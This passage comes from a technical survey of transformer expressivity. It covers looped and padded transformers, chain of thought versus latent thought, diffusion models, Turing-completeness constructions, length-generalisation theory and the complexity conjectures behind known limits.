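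It then runs the circuit. Every gate starts as "undefined". Each loop applies two layers, which evaluate gates as in Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier construction for circuits of limited depth, but leave a gate undefined if any of its inputs is still undefined. For example, suppose a circuit's output is a majority gate, which outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs, x₁, (x₂ OR x₃) and (NOT x₃), are 1. On the input 101, one loop sets the OR gate to 1 and the NOT gate to 0. In the next loop, the majority gate has inputs 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. The gates can appear in any order in the description because each one stays undefined until all its inputs are defined.

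The reduction adds dummy gates to the circuit's description so that the model loops enough times. The circuit's depth may be c(log n)^d for some constant c, while the model loops only (log N)^d times on a description of length N. Adding gates until N is at least nᶜ makes log N at least c log n. For n = 1,024, c = 3 and d = 1, the circuit has depth 30, and the model loops 30 times on a description with 1,024³ symbols.

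The levels TC1, TC2 and so on alternate with those of NC:

NCd ⊆ ACd ⊆ TCd ⊆ NCd+1

Together, these levels make up NC, so padded transformers with polylogarithmically many loops can solve exactly the problems in NC. The first level includes evaluating Boolean formulas and deciding whether a fixed context-free grammar generates a string. These transformers cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

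Svete and colleagues found that the theorem depends on precision in the same way as the one for padding alone. With a constant number of bits per number and vectors of length proportional to log n, (log n)^d loops give AC^d instead of TC^d. The difference matters less with loops than without them, because AC^(d+1) contains TC^d. Another factor of log n loops therefore makes up for the missing precision, and both versions converge to NC as d grows.

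The constant-precision version also relies more on its position encodings, which have to supply the results of divisions that the transformer can't carry out itself. With simpler encodings, it might not benefit from loops. The layers don't have to share weights. A transformer with (log n)^d separate layers reaches the same classes if a procedure with logarithmic memory can generate all its weights.

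### Hidden vectors against written steps

Looped transformers keep intermediate results as vectors, while a chain of thought turns them into tokens. Coconut, a method from Meta, runs step by step like a chain of thought but feeds the last hidden vector back in instead of a token. Xu and Sato compare all three in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, where "latent thought" covers both looped transformers and Coconut.

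A chain of thought can evaluate a circuit with one token per gate, while latent thought needs only a number of iterations proportional to the circuit's depth. The seven-gate circuit for the parity of two bits, for example, is four gates deep, so four iterations can replace the seven tokens.

With logarithmic precision and vectors that may grow polynomially, latent thought with (log n)^k iterations solves exactly the problems in TC^k. Chains of thought with (log n)^k tokens stay within TC^(k−1). The proof cuts such a chain into (log n)^(k−1) pieces of log n tokens each, and a constant-depth circuit can handle each piece because logarithmic chains stay within TC^0. For n = 1,024 and k = 2, the chain has 100 tokens, and the circuit needs 10 stages instead of 100. If the levels of the TC hierarchy differ, latent thought can therefore solve more problems than chain of thought in the same polylogarithmic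 number of steps.

A loop step takes more computation than a chain-of-thought step, because a loop recomputes every position, while a decoder generating a new token can reuse the stored keys and values of earlier positions. Xu and Sato argue that the time per step is still comparable, because reading the stored values leaves much of the hardware idle. Their theorem is therefore about waiting time rather than total computation. Saunshi and colleagues show that m loops can replace m deterministic chain-of-thought steps, but, as *Looped Transformers* points out, their construction also uses m extra token positions, longer vectors and more attention heads.

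Chains of thought have an advantage when randomness helps. For instance, counting the colourings of a graph exactly can be intractable, while approximating the count by random sampling is feasible. A chain of thought can use this method because it samples its tokens, whereas the latent models in the comparison are deterministic. The advantage may come from the random choices rather than from writing out intermediate steps.

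### Text diffusion

A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that an idealised version has the same power as a padded looped transformer, with denoising steps in place of loops and the positions in the answer in place of padding tokens.

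Diffusion models with constant precision, (log n)^d denoising steps and polynomially many positions recognize exactly the languages in ACd. Logarithmically many steps are enough to recognize every regular language, while a chain of thought with that many tokens stays within AC0 at the same precision. A diffusion model can also simulate a chain of thought by filling in one position at a time. It needs extra positions to store intermediate results, because only tokens carry over from one step to the next.

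The idealised model can choose which positions to fill and can overwrite earlier tokens. Standard theoretical analyses instead assume that the model fills positions at random and predicts every possible blank correctly. Svete and Sabharwal prove that the model can't go beyond AC0 under those assumptions. The random order might put the final answer first, so the model must be able to produce it without any intermediate steps.

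In *LED*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) study diffusion models that work on blocks of constant size. Such models stay within TC0 if they can't rewrite tokens and take only logarithmically many steps. Models that can rewrite tokens can solve every problem in NC1 with a constant number of positions, but this result allows polynomially many steps. Rewriting lets a model reuse a small workspace, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the number of steps also differs.

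Zhou and colleagues also added a rewritable draft to a masked model. Compared with standard fine-tuning, this raised average scores across eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science by 11.4 points for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B and by 7.7 points for one based on Qwen3-8B. These gains could come from the extra computation and the chance to correct mistakes that the draft provides, so they don't show that the model has moved to a higher complexity class.

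### Trained looped models

Looped language models usually run a number of loops that doesn't depend on the input length. With any fixed limit on that number, the theorems about ordinary fixed-depth transformers apply to them, and they stay within TC0. But the logarithm of the input length grows so slowly that a fixed limit is less restrictive than it sounds.

Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens each. In all four of their comparisons, looping improved mathematical accuracy over a model with the same number of distinct layers and no repetition. Compared with a model that has 24 distinct layers, and therefore the same total depth, the results were mixed:

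| Distinct layers | Times applied | Difference in mathematical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | +5.0 points |
| 8 | 3 | −0.9 points |
| 6 | 4 | +0.5 points |
| 4 | 6 | −4.5 points |

Even the best looped model, which had a higher average accuracy than the comparison model (34.3% against 29.3%), was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.90 against 7.40. This may be because distinct layers can store more facts, while repeated layers are enough for additional reasoning steps.

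Extra loops at test time bring diminishing returns. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers and was trained with a varying number of repetitions. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In a separate speed test, going from 8 to 32 loops cut its speed from 726 to 201 tokens per second.

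Some models set the number of loops separately for each token. Trained on the same 20 billion tokens, a Mixture-of-Recursions model with up to two loops scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary transformer while using about three-quarters of the computation. This saves work on easy tokens, whereas in the theorems the number of loops grows with the length of the input.

An experiment by Kohli and colleagues, also covered in *Looped Transformers*, is closer to the theory. They trained a model with eight loops on problems that required up to 12 reasoning steps. When they gave the trained model more loops, it solved some problems that required more steps than any in its training data.

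## Turing completeness under realistic attention, precision and memory, 2023 to 2026

A transformer with polynomially many loops or chain-of-thought tokens stays within P. Only a chain of unlimited length makes transformers Turing complete. The proofs of 2019 to 2021 also relied on hard attention, numerical precision that grows during the computation, and a context that keeps every token. Later work has removed these assumptions, but each construction needs more of some other resource.

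### Counting instead of looking things up

The last-write lookup of the early proofs is unreliable with softmax on long runs, so Jiang and colleagues avoid it by simulating a counter machine instead. This machine, which Minsky studied in 1961, stores whole numbers in a few counters and has no tape. At each step it can test whether a counter is zero and add a fixed amount to each counter. Counter machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

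At each step, the transformer writes one token that identifies the rule the machine applied. A counter's value is its starting value plus all the changes so far, so the model only has to count how often each token occurs. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly does this, since it returns each token's share of the sequence.

For example, a counter machine can check whether a word has an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from that number. On the input abaaa, the model writes "subtract" twice. The sequence now has seven tokens, of which 4/7 are a's and 2/7 are "subtract". Since 4/7 − 2 × 2/7 = 0, the model accepts. With an odd number of a's, the difference jumps from positive to negative without reaching zero, no rule applies, and the model rejects.

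The construction needs feed-forward units that jump from 0 to 1, though ReLU units can approximate them at any given length. It also multiplies attention scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak did.

Without position encodings, the counting method works if the order of the letters doesn't matter, or if the letters come in fixed blocks, such as a's followed by b's. Because counting ignores order, the method can't recognise palindromes, however long the chain of thought. On inputs of up to n letters, an automaton with polynomially many states can do whatever these counting programs do, but an automaton that checks palindromes of n bits must store the first half, which takes at least 2^(n/2) states.

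Jiang and colleagues fix this with a relative position encoding that is the same for every Turing machine. It determines which earlier positions each position counts. The rule uses the position's number in binary, without the digits up to and including the first 0. The places of the 1s in the remaining digits, counting from the left, give the selected positions. For example, 43 is 101011, which leaves 1011, so position 43 selects positions 1, 3 and 4.

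On the input abaa, the model writes dummy tokens until the current position selects exactly the a's, at position 43, and then writes a marker. It does the same for the b, reaching position 100. Together, 43 and 100 describe the whole input, and the model can recover both numbers by counting the tokens before each marker. In an experiment, models trained on inputs of up to 100 tokens recognised binary prime numbers of 201 to 300 tokens with 100% accuracy when they used relative encodings and 0% accuracy when they didn't.

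This method is extremely slow. The dummy tokens alone number more than two trillion for an input of 40 letters. Brösamle and Eckstein add that a counter machine can take exponentially longer than the Turing machine it simulates, and that the model then needs about as many bits per number as the Turing machine takes steps. The theorem therefore shows only that softmax attention is sufficient in principle.

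### Low precision in a growing model

Brösamle and Eckstein keep the Turing machine as the model to simulate and let the transformer grow instead. In their initial hard-attention construction, every vector entry is −1, 0 or 1. They write each position number in binary, with one entry per bit and −1 in place of 0. The dot product of two encoded r-bit numbers is r if they are equal and at most r − 2 otherwise, so the gap is at least 2 however long the context is.

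This makes it easy to replace hard attention with softmax. If the best score is ahead by β, the two versions' attention weights differ by a total of at most 2n·exp(−β). For a million tokens, a lead of 16 keeps this below 1/4. With Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash, the scores of neighbouring cells numbered around a million differ by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so the scores would have to be multiplied by more than 10²⁵ to reach a lead of 16.

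An extra feed-forward step then removes the remaining error by moving any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value. This is practical because there are only three values to restore.

Earlier constructions find the head position in one layer by averaging all the moves, but an average is a fraction. Brösamle and Eckstein's model avoids this average but needs more layers. It writes the head position into the chain at regular intervals and adds the moves since then, one per layer. It also uses a binary search over several layers to find the last write to a cell. The number of layers and the vector length therefore grow with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. The 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but a longer run may need a larger model.

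### Reusing the context

Simulating a Turing machine with a plain chain of thought still requires a context as long as the machine's run, because any earlier token may record the most recent write to some tape cell.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that a transformer can be Turing complete with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision. The transformer simulates a Post machine, an automaton that stores its tape as a queue. At each step, the machine removes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back. The context window serves as the queue, so generating tokens continually rewrites the tape. Each new token depends only on the oldest token in the window, which holds the next symbol, and the newest, which holds the machine's state. One layer with one hard-attention head is enough.

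The tape circulates through the queue. Moving the head right takes few tokens, but moving it left takes about a full rotation of the queue, so simulating t steps on s cells can take on the order of t · s tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate such a transformer by storing only the tokens in the window. Li and Wang conclude that constant-size transformers with a window of s(n) tokens solve exactly the problems solvable in memory proportional to s(n), provided that the window is at least as long as the input. A polynomial window gives PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. PSPACE contains P and NP, but its hardest problems may require exponentially long chains of thought.

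Their follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), reduces the number of tokens by using several queues, each with its own attention head. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), 6k queues reduce the factor s to s^(1/k) for a one-tape machine. With a million cells and 12 queues, each machine step takes on the order of 1,000 tokens instead of a million.

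The model's size is constant only if the position encoding is left out of the count. That encoding has to mark the oldest token in the window, so it changes with the window's length. The follow-up treats it as part of the architecture rather than as learned parameters. Brösamle and Eckstein object that the construction is therefore not fully uniform, and that the window has to be made large enough in advance to hold the most memory any input might need.

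### Erasing and summarising

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a model erase reasoning it no longer needs. The model marks where a piece of reasoning begins, where its result begins and where the result ends. When it writes the last marker, a fixed rule deletes the reasoning and the markers but keeps the result. Pieces of reasoning can be nested, like function calls in a program.

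To simulate a Turing machine, PENCIL periodically replaces its transcript with a summary of the current tape, state and head position. If a machine works on 1,000 cells for a million steps, writing a summary after every step would take about a billion tokens. PENCIL therefore summarizes only once the transcript is twice as long as the summary would be. In this example, it starts from a summary of 1,000 tokens, simulates 1,000 steps and then writes a new summary, so the context never exceeds about 3,000 tokens and the whole run takes about two million.

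In general, a computation of t steps on s cells takes a number of tokens proportional to t and a context length proportional to s. With a polynomially long context, PENCIL can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, while a plain chain of thought that must fit in such a context can solve only those in P.

Erasing also shortens contexts greatly in practice. One test was to decide whether quantified Boolean formulas are true, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Such a formula is true if some variables can be chosen to make it hold whatever values the others take. With 10 variables, erasing cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. On a logic puzzle with five houses, a 25-million-parameter model reached 97% accuracy with PENCIL and 25% with a plain chain. Both models had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off whatever didn't fit. Plain chains could exceed 150,000 tokens,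 so the comparison mainly shows the effect of running out of memory.

Brösamle and Eckstein also combine summaries with low-precision softmax attention. The model's size then depends on the logarithm of the memory used rather than the number of steps. For a Turing machine that takes t steps on s cells, the constructions compare as follows, up to constant factors:

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers and vector length | Tokens written | Context |
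|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | log t | Fixed | t | t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | t | Fixed | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, plain chain | Softmax | log log t | log t | t | t |
| Li and Wang, one queue | Hard | Fixed | Fixed | t · s | s |
| Yang and colleagues, PENCIL | Hard | log s | Fixed | t | s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Softmax | log log s | log s | t | s |

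Where the model's size or precision grows, t and s stand for the largest run that it has to handle.

To see whether size or precision matters more in trained models, Brösamle and Eckstein taught small transformers to solve Sudokus by depth-first search. Six layers were enough with summaries, but with plain chains of up to 16,384 tokens, models of the same size failed well before that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This agrees with their theory, although the extra layers might also have helped by making the task easier to learn. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each.

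### One model for every program

All these constructions build a separate transformer for each Turing machine, whereas users of a language model give the same model different prompts. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program. Their contribution is a simple and efficient construction. The existence of such a transformer is unsurprising, because the earlier constructions also apply to a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of another machine and runs it.

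The programs work on two tapes of 0s and 1s, with instructions to halt, move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol. The chain of thought records the execution. Simulating t steps of any Turing machine takes at most about t log t tokens, so using one transformer for every task needs only slightly more tokens than building a separate one for each. The proof still uses hard attention and log precision.

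In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an external memory to Flan-U-PaLM, an existing Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The memory was needed because a deterministic model with a bounded context is only a finite automaton. With a suitable set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. However, ordinary code outside the model did some of the computation by parsing the model's outputs.

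In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the parser and the separate memory. The context window slides along a long sequence one token at a time, and the model adds each output to the end of the whole sequence rather than directly after the window. If the model writes one token per step, the unread part of the sequence never grows and the system has the power of a machine with linear memory, but if it may sometimes write two, it can simulate any Turing machine.

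For the same universal machine, Schuurmans and colleagues needed 2,027 rules, each specifying what to write after a particular pair of symbols. With a single system prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Because decoding is deterministic and the simulation uses no other rules, this finite test covers every possible input. But a lookup table with 2,027 entries would also pass, so the test shows little about the model's own abilities. The unlimited memory comes from the sequence outside the context window.

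### What a finite window allows

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is true of deployed models in general. They fix the weights, the precision and the window, and vary only the software that decides which tokens enter the window:

| How the software handles long sequences | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary that fits in the window | At most what a finite automaton can |
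| Slides the window along and adds one token at the end per step | Exactly what a machine with linear memory can |
| Adds one or two tokens per step, or gives the model a read-write memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

Summaries achieve much less here than in PENCIL because the window is fixed, while PENCIL's context grows with the memory that a problem requires.

Cui and colleagues would reserve "Turing-complete" for such fixed systems. In their view, a proof in which the window or the precision grows describes a family of models, like a circuit family with a different circuit for each input length. That description fits Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, which needs more layers for longer runs. It is less convincing for constructions that keep the same weights at every length, because lengthening the context is then more like lengthening a Turing machine's tape than building a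 new machine.

A model with a fixed window and no outside memory is a finite automaton, but it can have so many states that we can infer little from this about what it can do in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of that size can hold any one of 10^1,280,000 different texts, and the automaton can have a separate state for each.

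## What trained models learn of what they can express, 2022 to 2026

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Chiang and Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computed parity, but they couldn't train a transformer to learn it. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings. Researchers have since looked for rules that separate what transformers learn from what they can only express. The usual test is length generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than those in the training data.

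### Why parity is hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to average sensitivity, the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For strings of about a thousand bits, this average is about 1,000 for parity, 25 for majority and 1 for reporting the first bit.

On long inputs, a single bit has a large effect on the output only if the weights are large or layer normalisation magnifies it. Let s be the average sensitivity, B the total magnification by layer normalisation, H the number of heads per layer, and C a number that grows with the size of the weights. Then

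C · average(B²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n

The right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n for parity, so longer inputs need larger weights or more magnification, but it stays bounded for majority and the first bit.

Solutions that depend on tiny differences are fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, the outputs for 999-bit inputs are so close to zero that changing the weights enough to raise them all by 0.00001 would make the model answer "odd" every time.

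Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer computing parity is sensitive to small changes in its weights. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, sharpness on long inputs is at least about s/n, where n is the input length and s is the average number of input bits that would each change the correct output if flipped. Flipping any bit changes parity, so s equals n and the bound is about 1. A squared change of 1 is enough to move the output from ±1 to 0, where the model is guessing. However small the change in the weights, it has this effect once the inputs are long enough. Solutions for parity therefore occupy tiny, isolated regions among all possible weights.

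In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When models learned parity on 25 bits, their error dropped suddenly, just as sharpness jumped. Training can therefore find sharp solutions on short inputs. The theorem describes where the solutions lie, not how training reaches them, and it covers only encoders.

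It also helps explain why a chain of thought makes parity easier. Expressivity can't explain this, because a transformer can compute parity without a chain. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. With this chain, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

### A counting language that predicts generalisation

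Transformers also generalise poorly when copying strings with repeated parts. Sensitivity does not explain this failure, because each output symbol depends on only one input symbol. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a small programming language, C-RASP, to predict which tasks transformers will generalise on.

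A C-RASP program can count how many positions up to the current one meet a condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and use the results as conditions for further counting. To compute majority, a program counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals at the last position. To check brackets nested at most four deep, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets at every position, and accepts if the difference stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. An extended version for models with position encodings can also look a fixed number of places back and test properties of a position, such as whether it is even.

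Parity has no such program, even in the extended version. Neither does the flip-flop task, in which a model must recall the value written most recently, because counting the 0s and 1s written so far doesn't reveal which came last. Such a program also can't copy arbitrary strings, because it keeps only a fixed number of counts. After 1,000 bits, each count is about 10 bits long, while copying requires all 1,000 bits.

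Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises on every task that has a program in the extended language. For each n, the learner picks nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2, with penalties for extra layers, large weights and attention to distant positions. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length n. This works because the penalties leave only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake that rules it out.

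Gradient descent gives no such guarantee, but the experiments matched the prediction. Models trained on lengths up to 50 generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on majority and sorting, but not on parity, addition or copying with repeats. Among 17 regular languages, they generalised on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. All these tasks are in TC0, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) concludes that C-RASP is a more precise guide than TC0 to which tasks transformers will generalise on.

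Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, extend the prediction to the number of layers. They prove that C-RASP has exactly the same expressive power, layer for layer, as transformers that have no position encodings and round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. Their test strings alternate between runs of a's and runs of b's, and the model has to predict which symbols may come next.

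With three runs, one layer is enough. If the current symbol is an a, the model only needs to know whether there has been a b, which tells the first run from the third. With four runs, it must also tell the second run from the fourth. For example, aaabb ends in its second run and aabab in its fourth, yet both contain three a's and two b's and end in b. Two layers can solve this by first marking every a that follows a b and then checking whether there are any marks. In general, k layers should handle k + 2 runs. The measured accuracies were:

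| Runs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 11% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 37% | 100% |

The boundary is less clear in deeper models. Models with five layers reached 75% on eight runs, which should take six layers. Models with ten layers reached only 62% on twelve runs, which they should be able to handle.

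Until 2026 there was no general way to tell whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides this for programs without positional operations. It runs in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language. Small differences between languages can change the answer. The language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language of strings built from ab and aabb does not.

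The reason is easier to see if a is a step up and b is a step down. In the first language, a walk that goes below its starting level must take two steps down before it comes back up. Counting how often it has arrived at each level therefore shows where it is in the current block. In the second language, a walk one step above the start may be on its way up or down. The latest letter would show which, but counts don't identify it.

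Yang and colleagues trained models on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near-perfect well beyond 50 symbols for languages with a program, but fell sharply soon after 50 for the others. These results are from the best random seed for each language, with model settings selected for accuracy on the longest strings. They therefore show that a transformer can learn to generalise on the languages with a program, but don't show that a typical training run will produce one that does.

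### How long the training inputs must be

The idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise from some training length onwards, but the guarantee does not specify that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for two-layer programs, because the required length grows faster than any computable function. This holds even if the learner sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly.

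The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers. A two-layer program can check whether a string's letter counts satisfy an equation such as x · y = z, and a combination of these checks can encode any such system. If the required length were computable, one could decide whether the system has a solution by running the program on every string up to that length.

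The bound applies to the worst program of each size, so ordinary tasks may need only short examples. If the model also rounds values inside attention to a fixed number of bits, training examples of length exponential in the program's size are always enough, and some programs need examples that long.

### Chains of thought with a fixed vocabulary

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, apply the same approach to chains of thought. Their C-RASP programs choose each new token using counts over the input and the chain so far. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the yes-or-no problems these programs can solve are all in TC0. Transformers can express a solution to the S5 word problem using a chain of linear length, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no chain for that problem has this guarantee of length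 generalisation.

Kraus and colleagues predict that for problems outside TC0, the idealised learner will fail at infinitely many training lengths, though perhaps only on test inputs much longer than the training inputs. A real model might therefore still generalise to inputs somewhat longer than it was trained on.

Two operations cause the barrier. Many chains of thought copy long strings, and simulating a Turing machine requires finding the last write to a cell, which is the flip-flop task. Kraus and colleagues avoid both operations by changing the tokens.

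First, each input position or tape cell gets its own label, which they call a signpost token. The model can then find a cell by matching labels instead of working out positions. Second, the chain records changes rather than values. Suppose a cell starts as 1 and the chain logs the changes 1→0, 0→1 and 1→0. To find the current value, the model takes 1 for the starting symbol and 0 for the other. It then adds the number of changes into each symbol and subtracts the number out of it:

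- for 0, the result is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1;
- for 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The cell therefore holds 0. Only counts matter, so the model doesn't need to know which change came last.

With both modifications, the idealised learner generalises on simulations of any Turing machine, using four tokens per step on a one-tape machine. The guarantee comes from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), which extends C-RASP to unlimited vocabularies. The number of labels must grow with the problem, and in practice a context of N tokens needs about N/2. Short training inputs can cover these labels if the numbering starts at a random point.

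Kraus and colleagues tested these changes on 25-million-parameter models trained on problems up to length 30. For parity, an ordinary chain that wrote the running parity after every bit failed on longer strings, but one that wrote a token only when the parity changed generalised to twice the training length. For tracking swaps of five objects, chains with labels worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and logging changes improved them further. These results come from the best three runs for each format. The swap task also needed extra weight on important tokens during training.

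### Proofs that training finds a chain

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient-based training can find a working chain of thought. The paper studies a one-layer softmax transformer without position encodings, trained on complete chains. Each problem gives the value of one variable and a list of rules, such as b = −a, for computing each further variable from the one before it.

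Gradient descent on problems of constant length provably finds a solution, but how far that solution generalises depends on how the actions relate to the states. In addition modulo 6, exactly one number takes any given state to any other, and the trained model generalises to lengths of about d^c, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When the task is to track one object through rearrangements of five, 24 rearrangements move the object from place 1 to place 3. This ambiguity dilutes the model's attention, so the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

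The same group can appear in either form. If the state is the whole arrangement of five objects, exactly one rearrangement turns any given state into any other. The difference in generalisation therefore does not simply reflect the difference between TC0 and NC1.

Self-training can extend the shorter range of problem lengths. The model solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, trains on the chains of thought it produced, and repeats. Nine doublings take it from length 2 to length 1,024. This result is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem with a chain of thought.

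It doesn't contradict the barrier for fixed vocabularies, because every step has its own variable name, so longer problems need more names. Kraus and colleagues point out that these names play much the same role as their own labels.

Ran-Milo and colleagues train without example chains of thought and reward the model only for a correct final answer. The task is again to follow one of two chains of arrows, each with n points, to its end. They analyse a one-layer transformer without softmax, initialised with a slight bias towards following the arrows. Here too the vocabulary grows with the problem, with one token for each point and each possible arrow.

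This training works if a constant share of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end. The model then learns to follow the arrows one at a time, in training time polynomial in n. The proof also requires all the other examples to be hard, but the experiments work without this condition. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in n.

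This is because an untrained model wanders and sometimes jumps between the two chains, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump, so a slightly better rule earns almost no extra reward. If it starts near the end, one or two correct steps are enough to get there.

### Pretrained language models

The same pattern appears in larger models that have already learned from general text. Ran-Milo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, again rewarding mainly the final answer. They compared this model with one that had learned from written solutions to easier problems of the same kind. A problem's level measures how much reasoning it needs:

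| Model before reinforcement learning | Levels used in training | Level tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Trained on written solutions | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Trained on written solutions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Trained on written solutions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

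Easy examples still helped when the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. But training only on very easy problems also failed. On a version of the task with a single chain of equations, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the target and then computed the values in order.

Kraus and colleagues tested their token formats on the language models Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B without further training. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the models attempted 100 problems each at lengths 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Numbered labels generally improved the models' results on Boolean formulas and on swaps of five objects, with larger gains on longer problems. Without labels, accuracy on long problems sometimes fell below random guessing because the models stopped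 following the instructions.

In another test, the models read a program that repeatedly changed its variables and had to give the final values immediately. All three did much better when a comment on each line gave the old and new value, such as "1 -> 0". This fits the idea of counting changes, but the comments also repeat each new value, which could have helped on its own.

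## Which limits rest on unproved conjectures, and where those conjectures stand

Only a proof can show that a transformer cannot solve a problem, because experiments can show only that training failed to find a solution. Most such proofs place the transformer in one complexity class and assume that a larger class contains problems outside it. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved or refuted any of these assumptions.

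| Limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No transformer of fixed depth solves the S5 word problem in one pass, even with polynomial padding, and neither do S4 and Mamba | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| No such transformer decides whether a path joins two points of an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L |
| No such transformer evaluates arbitrary circuits, so a polynomial chain of thought achieves more than polynomial padding | TC0 ≠ P |
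| No padded transformer with polylogarithmically many loops evaluates arbitrary circuits | NC ≠ P |
| Latent thought achieves more than chain of thought in the same polylogarithmic number of steps | The levels TC0, TC1, TC2 and so on differ |
| Telling one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2 takes about log N layers | A conjecture about rounds of communication in computing clusters |
| No algorithm computes attention in much less than quadratic time | The orthogonal-vectors conjecture |

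TC0 ≠ P is the safest of the first four assumptions, because it can fail only if the other three fail too. Neither TC0 ≠ NC1 nor NC ≠ P is known to imply the other. TC0 circuits might solve every problem in NC1 even if some problems in P are not in NC, or NC might equal P even if TC0 circuits can't solve everything in NC1.

At least one inclusion further up the chain must be strict. A theorem from 1965 shows that machines with polynomial memory can solve problems that machines with polylogarithmic memory can't. Every problem in uniform NC can be solved with polylogarithmic memory, so uniform NC differs from PSPACE. No log-precision transformer can therefore decide quantified Boolean formulas of every length in one pass, and adding polynomial padding and polylogarithmically many loops doesn't change that. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, but the problem probably has no efficient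 algorithm of any kind.

### How good the evidence is

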